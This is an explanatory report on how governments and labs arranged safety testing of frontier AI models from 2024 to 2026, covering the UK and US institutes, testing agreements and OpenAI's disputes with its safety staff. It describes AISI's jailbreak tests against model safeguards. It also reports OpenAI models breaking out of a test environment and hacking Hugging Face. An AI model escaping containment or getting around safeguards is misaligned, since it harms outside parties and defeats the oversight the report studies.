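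The government presented this as continuity. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). That fairly describes most of the tests AISI had published, but not its original remit. When Rishi Sunak announced the institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, The Independent reported. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" about the change.

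Politics probably did affect this step, although AISI had stopped prioritising bias about a year before. Earlier the same week, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that AI should be free of ideological bias. Bias had by then become an awkward subject for AISI, a British institute that relied on American companies and a partner agency in Washington.

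### Who tests for these harms in 2026

In his letter, Kyle assigned work on bias to other parts of his department. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations can use AI safely. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models before release. Researchers still do much of the published bias testing on models that are already public, as Hofmann and colleagues did.

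Child sexual abuse images are the main exception. Developers could not lawfully test whether a model would produce them, because making or possessing such an image is a crime even for a tester. The UK government therefore planned to let approved bodies, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a child protection charity, test models for this and check their protections against intimate images made without consent. This would give external testing for a social harm a legal basis that AISI's own tests lack. The need is growing, since the IWF found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence that covers AI models optimised to make such images.

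The same Act lets ministers make rules on AI safety, particularly on illegal content, but they had not used that power by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). In November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposed that AISI help build up private firms that check AI systems in use. This would bring AISI closer to what the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that helping these firms would go beyond AISI's remit as a security research body, so ministers would first have to decide to widen that remit again.

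## Why companies' own safety claims were not enough

A company that tests its own model chooses the questions, the pass mark, the release date and which results to publish. It also earns money from the release, and a delay may let a rival release first. Even honest staff may stop looking for problems a little early or interpret an unclear result favorably, and readers of the published results have no way to tell whether this happened.

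The choice of questions alone can decide the result of a safety test. A developer that had tested GPT-3.5 only with direct questions about race would have missed its bias against African American English. Developers have just as much room for judgement when they set pass marks, as the doubts about Anthropic's threshold for help with new weapons showed.

Companies can limit this freedom by publishing a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. But they still write the framework themselves and judge whether they have complied with it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who used to work on ethics and policy at Google DeepMind, told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their own policies or using credible methods.

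The companies could argue that they knew their models best and that a disaster would hurt them too. Some also thought that no laboratory test could replace real use. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises this approach and quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, who said in 2023: "You have to get it out and test it with people." Users do find faults that testers miss, and AISI acknowledged this limit in its own tests. But releasing a product to find its faults makes sense only if the company can correct them before they do much damage, as Google could with Gemini's pictures.

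### How well safeguards worked

In May 2024 AISI published figures on how well safeguards held in four of the five public models it had tested that spring.

The questions came from HarmBench, a public collection, and from a private set that AISI wrote. The private questions were requests for harmful information that people are unlikely to need for any innocent purpose, so a model could refuse them all with little inconvenience to ordinary users. AISI first asked the questions plainly, then used simple attacks to get past the refusals. An automated grader and human experts judged whether the model had complied.

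Under attack, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. With no attack, most complied fairly rarely, but one complied with up to 28% of the private questions.

Repeated tries raise the chance of at least one success, as with GPT-4's attempts to exploit known software flaws. A 45% chance of success on each try would give about 95% over five, so the first result does not mean that a single try almost always worked.

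An attack might also have made the answers less accurate, and therefore less dangerous. AISI checked this with harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy. This evidence is indirect because the harmful questions had no answer key, but it gives little reason to think the attacks made those answers much worse.

AISI used only the access available to any paying customer, so the companies could have run similar tests themselves. The results do not show that the companies had lied. Researchers already knew that simple attacks often worked, and a company that trains its model to refuse has not promised that the training will always work. But the public had no figure for how often such training failed. AISI provided one without naming the models. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model, but customers still could not tell which model was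 safest.

Safeguards have improved since then, though not evenly. In its December 2025 survey, AISI reported that every system it had tested had a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had become harder. An attack on one model's biological safeguards took ten minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while an attack on a later model took seven hours and required a new method. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

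The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That phrase overstates how general the trend was, because the figure compares two unnamed systems on one kind of request. AISI found that some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Some models answered certain harmful requests directly.

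More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how well they withstood attackers in a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them and which products it chooses to protect best. Since these are business decisions, outsiders cannot assume that an advanced model is well protected.

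### Haste and dissent at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The next day it announced the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had led its Superalignment team with Jan Leike. The team worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike also resigned that week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its staff to other groups. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it had promised to devote 20% of its computing power to this work. It never did so, according to sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

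Few former employees had spoken so openly. According to press reports cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024), OpenAI's exit agreements had barred departing employees from criticising the company for life, and those who did could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said in May that it would stop using and enforcing these terms. Until then, outsiders could not assume that former staff who stayed silent were satisfied.

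On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling on companies to give workers a right to warn regulators and the public about the risks of AI. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group offered few details, so the letter is weak evidence that any particular test was bad. It is better evidence that outsiders were not hearing what insiders knew, since people bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly be expected to publish the details.

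Three people told The Washington Post that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said in the 12 July article, which the Sun Journal republished. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers finished in a week.

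OpenAI did not dispute the timetable, but a spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, though he agreed that the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". His team had rehearsed in the weeks before and had testers standing by in several cities. Leaders had agreed in April that, if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

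The fallback plan was a real precaution, and staff had expected GPT-4o to pass. Nothing in the article suggests that the model was dangerous. But OpenAI had set the launch date before it had the test results. A fallback helps only if testers have time to recognise an alarming result, and OpenAI had warned its safety advisers that they would have little time to study the findings.

According to the *GPT-4o system card*, OpenAI's published account of the model's tests, the text version was public before two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI later wrote that it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4. Both statements can be true, because a company can invite outsiders to test some risks before release and others afterwards. But a reader who saw only the second statement would probably imagine a more thorough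 check than GPT-4o got.

Senator Warren's office cites a New York Times report of an earlier lapse, in which Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this and later admitted it. An internal review board is of limited use if a business partner can start using a model before the board approves it.

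### Testing without the company's permission

Companies' terms of service were also an obstacle for researchers who wanted to check a public model themselves. The terms forbid many harmful uses, and red-teamers have to attempt those uses to find out whether the model allows them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, reports that developers said they supported independent research but did not state clearly which tests they would allow. Researchers therefore did not know whether they might lose their accounts, and many hesitated to test OpenAI's models even though the company often enforced its rules loosely. The image company Midjourney went further, threatening account suspension or legal action in its terms and telling anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You".

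The paper called on companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules. Computer security has similar arrangements for people who look for flaws and report them responsibly.

A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal, since both may send the same requests. A promise covering anyone who claimed to be doing research would be easy to abuse, so someone has to decide who qualifies. An independent reviewer would be a better choice than the company, which can favour friendly researchers and so bring back part of the original problem.

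A safe harbour would also have helped only with models that were already public. It could have led to many more tests like AISI's safeguard tests, but not before a model's release.

### From the senators' letter to Altman's announcement

On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter containing twelve questions, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published. In the seventh, the senators cited the July Washington Post article on GPT-4o and asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release. In the ninth, they cited a Politico report on the British government's trouble getting access to new models and asked whether OpenAI would commit to giving US government agencies its "next foundation model" for testing before release. They wanted answers by 13 August.

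The senators had few options besides sending OpenAI a letter. The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) noted that a broad AI law was becoming unlikely that year as the election approached, and that the White House was relying mostly on voluntary promises. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, thought the letter was not enough and wanted hearings and an investigation.

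OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July. Senator Warren's office quotes him as writing that the company was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US institute early access to its next model. On 1 August, ten days after the senators had written, Altman said on X that the company had been working with the institute on the early-access agreement, according to VentureBeat. He also repeated the promise of 20% of computing power for safety and said that OpenAI had changed its non-disparagement terms.

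The order of events does not establish that the senators' request led to government testing. Kwon and Altman both described talks that were already under way, but neither said when they began. The talks may have started months before the letter or only shortly before it. A company and a federal agency would have had to move unusually fast to begin negotiating after 22 July and have an agreement in sight by the end of the month. The US institute also had its own reason to seek access, since testing models was part of its job.

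The letter more likely affected the announcement than the decision. Altman's three subjects match the senators' first, second and ninth questions, and he made a public statement while the agreement was still unsigned. Without the letter, OpenAI might well have waited to announce the agreement until there was something to sign. Telling senators and the public that an agreement was coming would also have made it harder for the company to back out, so the letter could have mattered even if the talks came first. Dated drafts or emails between OpenAI and the institute from before 22 July would help settle how much difference the senators made.

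Altman had also promised less than the announcement might suggest. On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked whether the agreement would let the institute "delay or halt the release of a model". With early access alone, a government can find a problem, but the company still decides what to do about it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US institute later that month.

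### The dismissals of October 2026

Two years later, OpenAI was again in a dispute with its safety staff, this time over their contact with outside evaluators. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause their development.

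OpenAI let two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. The groups published their findings in late August. On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

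OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had violated policy more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons.

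The researchers gave their own accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from the three to OpenAI's safety committees, adds that Wang opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny giving the press information about OpenAI's Astra model.

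The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and the letter describes extensive contact with outsiders as part of Korbak's and Balesni's work. They disagree about whether any of this broke the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. OpenAI has records that could settle the matter but has not published them, and METR declined to comment. The researchers also have an interest in their own version, so outsiders cannot yet say who is right.

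Few companies would open their records to evaluators if they could not punish people who mishandle secrets, but evaluators also need employees who will talk to them frankly. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had made former coworkers afraid to do so, and they asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

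OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November it announced agreements for METR and three other outside groups to place assessors inside the company. But the access was narrower than Altman had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, another of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

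OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he also concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused the narrower terms.

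## What the labs agreed to, and how the terms changed

By the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed an agreement to give the US institute access to their major new models before release. The other leading developers had promised less. The agreements were voluntary, and officials published few of their terms. More companies have signed since, and testers now often get models with reduced safeguards or none. But companies can still decline to take part, and by late 2026 the US institute had stopped publishing its findings.

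### Doubts about access in spring 2024

After the Bletchley summit, British ministers told Parliament that companies would let the UK institute test models before release, but the published statement did not include that promise. By April 2024 MPs wanted to know whether this was happening. On 17 April Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not tell the Commons which models the institute would test. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet handed over an unreleased model. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, records both events.

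In May AISI gave a more positive account, writing of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release. It said it had tested one frontier model this way, as the chancellor had announced in the Budget, but did not name the model. This fits Politico's report quite well, and if Politico was right, the model was probably Gemini.

The committee said the reported difficulties, if accurate, would be "a major concern". It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had changed their models as a result or had declined to. It also wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons.

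The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report referred cautiously to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley. But in the committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, its chair, Greg Clark, stated as fact that the summit had produced an agreement for developers to submit new models. Accounts also differed on which companies had made the promise. The committee counted nine developers, though its footnote lists ten names because Google and Google DeepMind appear separately. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* counted four.

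A company that had "yet to" hand over a model might have refused, but it might also have still been negotiating, as Matt Clifford told MPs the labs were in November 2023, or not have had a new model ready. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless took the reports as a sign that voluntary agreements were "fraying", and the government did little to correct that impression. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the technology department did not respond when asked whether it had tested all the promised models. A week earlier, the department had told the same publication that the agreements reached in Seoul that day "speak for themselves".

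### What sixteen companies signed in Seoul

The Seoul agreements did little to settle the question of access. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the summit that followed Bletchley. The copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page of the same name.

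Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The commitments do not specify who the outside red-teamers should be, what access they should get or whether they should finish before a model's release.

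The clause on outside evaluators is similarly loose. Companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and these assessments should consider external evaluations "as appropriate". The evaluators could be independent third parties, the company's home government or other bodies that government considers suitable. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the commitments, and in most cases the company decides what it means.

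The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the original sixteen companies was based in Britain. The British government had helped to arrange the commitments, but they gave its institute no particular standing with the American labs whose models it most wanted to test.

The main advance on the White House promises of 2023 was the use of risk thresholds. Each company agreed to describe the level at which a severe risk from its models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It would explain how it chose that level, give specific examples, and check how close its models came to it. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

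This is a strong promise, but the company controls every step in applying it. For example, a company might decide that a model must not give novices substantial help with a known biological weapon. If its tests suggest that a model can do so, the company can still release it after concluding that its safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold. Outsiders could reasonably dispute the threshold, the tests or the conclusion about the safeguards. Under the terms, companies should seek input on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but nobody else has to approve the result.

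A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Critics can therefore point out that a company has not kept its promise if its threshold is too vague to test. But companies can change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. They can also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though they should still share more detail with trusted actors.

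Outside testing remained optional under the last clause. Companies have to explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics and others in assessing risks, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but told Computer Weekly that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The commitments did not require any company to give the UK institute access to a model. Their most useful feature was the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, which would let outsiders compare each company's conduct with its published policy.

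### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the UK institute had tested the model before release and shared the results with the US institute. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the announcement. The two institutes could share results because they had formed a partnership in April under a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding written agreement to cooperate.

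Politico reported in April that Anthropic was one of the three companies that had yet to give access, so this had changed within about two months. The arrangement also meant that the US government was learning about an American company's unreleased model from a British test, while it did not yet have a published agreement of its own with any lab.

This was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic upgraded the model later in the year, and the two institutes tested that version together.

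### The August memoranda

The US institute announced its own agreements on 29 August, one memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. NIST's press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry.

Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. This was much more specific than anything in the Bletchley statement or the Seoul commitments, because it named the company, the government body that would get the model, and by when access should begin. Access after release was also valuable, since users keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable.

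The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. This suited a field that was still young, where testers disagreed about basic methods. It also meant that the institute would work alongside the companies whose models it assessed.

The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not say that the US agreements gave the UK institute any right to receive models, and the UK institute still had to arrange its own access.

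Several things that would matter in practice are missing from the public account:

- a minimum number of days for testing before release
- a definition of a "major" new model
- the kind of access, such as a version without safeguards
- a power to delay or stop a release
- a duty on the company to act on the feedback, or even answer it
- a duty on either side to publish the results
- penalties for withholding a model

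The memoranda may address some of these points. They could easily include a testing timetable that neither side wanted to publicize, but enforceable penalties are much less likely because a memorandum of understanding is not legally binding. The public also did not know whether the institute could delay a release, a question Senator Warren and Representative Trahan had asked three weeks earlier.

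The labs promised access before "public release", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told MeriTalk that the institute would help to test models "before widespread deployment". Neither phrase clearly covers a model that only staff or a few early customers can use. A check just before public release can therefore come too late for some harms. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during an internal test.

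In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former member of the US institute's staff recalls that in 2023 the Biden administration negotiated with company chief executives for voluntary access to their newest models before deployment, mainly to test for national security risks. The White House commitments published that July promised outside red-teaming but not access for government testers. The chief executives may have privately promised more, but the speaker joined the institute after those talks, so this recollection is weak evidence of what anyone promised at the time.

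### Who had agreed to what by the end of 2024

The table covers eight of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The last column leaves out access for the UK institute, because the evidence for it comes from company announcements and press reports.

| Company | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Agreement on access for the US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | August 2024 |
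| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | August 2024 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Google | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | None announced |
| xAI | No | Yes | None announced |
| *Primary source* | White House text | AGORA's copy | NIST |

A company could cooperate with testers without signing anything public, so it helps to keep the kinds of agreement separate. Politico had reported that Google was ahead of its rivals in giving the UK institute a model, but Google had no announced agreement with the US institute.

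It was also unclear whether these arrangements would last. In November, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institutes were showing their first real signs of collaboration. But the future of the US institute was in doubt, and the British government seemed to be moving away from making developers submit their models.

### From safety to national security

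The Trump administration kept the US institute but renamed it CAISI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. But it kept testing models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Neither account explains which clauses had changed.

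The two press releases illustrate the change in purpose. NIST's 2024 release refers repeatedly to AI safety and names the UK institute as a partner. The 2026 release mentions neither and focuses on national security and how American AI compares with other countries' AI. By then, the US institute had also become industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

The newer terms look better for testers in some ways. NIST disclosed that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. The agreements also support work in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part. One of the main arguments for government testing is that some knowledge about weapons is secret, and these terms address that.

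By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. But NIST still described any changes companies made to their products as voluntary and announced no minimum testing period.

### Britain's unpublished list

The UK institute also continued to rely on voluntary access. In a written answer in October 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its founding, and that it tested models before and after deployment.

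In January 2026 a questioner in Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in another written answer that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. The Commons committee had asked a similar question in May 2024, and the government still would not give an answer for each company.

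Narayan was somewhat more open in July, when he told Parliament that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Ministers have a reason not to disclose which models are under test, since a list could reveal a company's launch plans, and companies might then hand over fewer models. But that reason mostly disappears once a model is public. Without a list of past tests, Parliament cannot tell a company that always cooperates from one that does so only when it expects a good result.

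The companies also choose which governments to help. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. The UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Other countries had to rely on what the institute chose to publish about a model that might threaten their networks.

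### The framework that stayed private

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the order gives labs "up to 30 days" before release to submit a model. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

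The 30-day figure was the first public indication of how long American testers might have. If it is an upper limit, as the wording suggests, a company that submitted its model the day before launch would still comply. Even a full 30 days would be too short for some of the most informative tests. The largest published laboratory trial of AI help with biology gave participants eight weeks, and RAND's 2024 planning exercise took seven. Cyber tests fit much more easily, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the UK institute's hardest network took just over five hours.

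The framework seems to focus on cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes voluntary tests of models' ability to hack, which a White House official said were ready by the deadline. On the same day, 4 August, companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI went to Washington to review what Forlini called the current draft. It was therefore unclear whether the terms were final or the companies could still change them.

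The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only companies that might take part would know the details, so outsiders could not check them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

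Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and an attacker who saw them could learn which skills worry the government. Neither reason applies to the basic terms, such as which models qualify, how long testers get and what happens after a bad result. Publishing those terms would let outsiders see whether a company had kept to them.

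The government had shown in June that it did not depend entirely on goodwill, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market, and the government worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. The public account of the 2024 memoranda did not mention a power to hold up a model, but the government had that power outside the testing agreements. After June, a company would have had good reason to consider this when deciding whether to join a voluntary review.

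### The institute moves closer to the White House

Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that another executive order, in September 2026, directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its basic job of testing models has changed less often than its name, but its leadership and independence have become much less secure.

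Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was the institute's director for four days in the spring, and reports suggested that officials had pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

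In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official said the move was a response to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

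The Associated Press followed in November with an account from two former officials, who said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The details remain uncertain because the sources were anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but the two reports describe much the same change.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president may give its staff more influence and perhaps more funding, which the institute could use given its small budget. Both could happen. The case for government testers in 2024 rested largely on their independence from the companies, but an independent tester can still come under pressure from politicians who want a model released or want to punish its developer.

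Publication would be the best protection, because outside experts could compare the government's decisions with its evidence. But by August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on AI systems. The public account of the 2024 memoranda had included no duty to publish, so two years later outsiders had little to cite in arguing that the institute should. By then OpenAI, which the institute tests, had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

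### The September accord and the promise of auditors

The White House also negotiated a separate voluntary accord in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft did not sign, though it had signed a testing agreement with the US institute in May. NIST had not announced testing agreements with Meta or Nvidia by May.

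The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
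| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

Four of the five items concern the company's own staff, plans and board. Only the auditor has to come from outside.

An auditor with access to records and staff could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which the government's tests of what a model can do cannot show. Critics in 2024 had complained that nobody outside the companies was checking this. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and the list does not specify what the auditor must examine, whom it may interview or whether it will publish anything. Those details determine how useful an audit is, as the dispute over OpenAI's outside assessors had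 shown only weeks before.

The pledges are still voluntary. They set no date by which an auditor has to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

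## Why the labs agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, although no law obliged them to. They may have worried about their own models, wanted to head off stricter laws, or thought they would gain more than they gave up, and each motive would lead them to behave differently.

| Main motive | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Concern about harm | Companies ask for tests before anyone presses them, accept some cost, and support rules that bind them too |
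| Pending law | Companies sign when a law looks likely and lose interest once the threat has passed |
| Self-interest | The companies with the most to gain sign first, on terms that cost them little |

Anthropic's record is mostly consistent with agreeing to testing out of concern about safety and ethics, while OpenAI's is consistent with wanting federal oversight instead of state law. The published terms required so little that neither company needed a strong motive to accept them.

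### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made the case for third-party testing in a March 2024 essay, five months before it signed a testing agreement. It began by arguing that rules written for one industry fit frontier models badly, because developers can adapt a model to a huge range of uses and each resulting product inherits some of the model's abilities and weaknesses.

Anthropic already tested its models under its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and released only those that passed. But Anthropic called such testing "insufficient" because it depended on decisions by single private companies. It argued for tests that the public could trust and that were mandatory for every frontier developer, like those already used for food, medicine, cars and aircraft.

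The essay proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run a fast, broad, automated test on their own systems. This test would tolerate false alarms to miss as little as possible. Only models it flagged would go on to a thorough test, probably led by human experts.

Suppose developers screen 400 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The screen flags 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the rest. Experts would then examine 133 models, about a third of the total, of which 19 are dangerous and 114 are harmless. The screen would miss one dangerous model.

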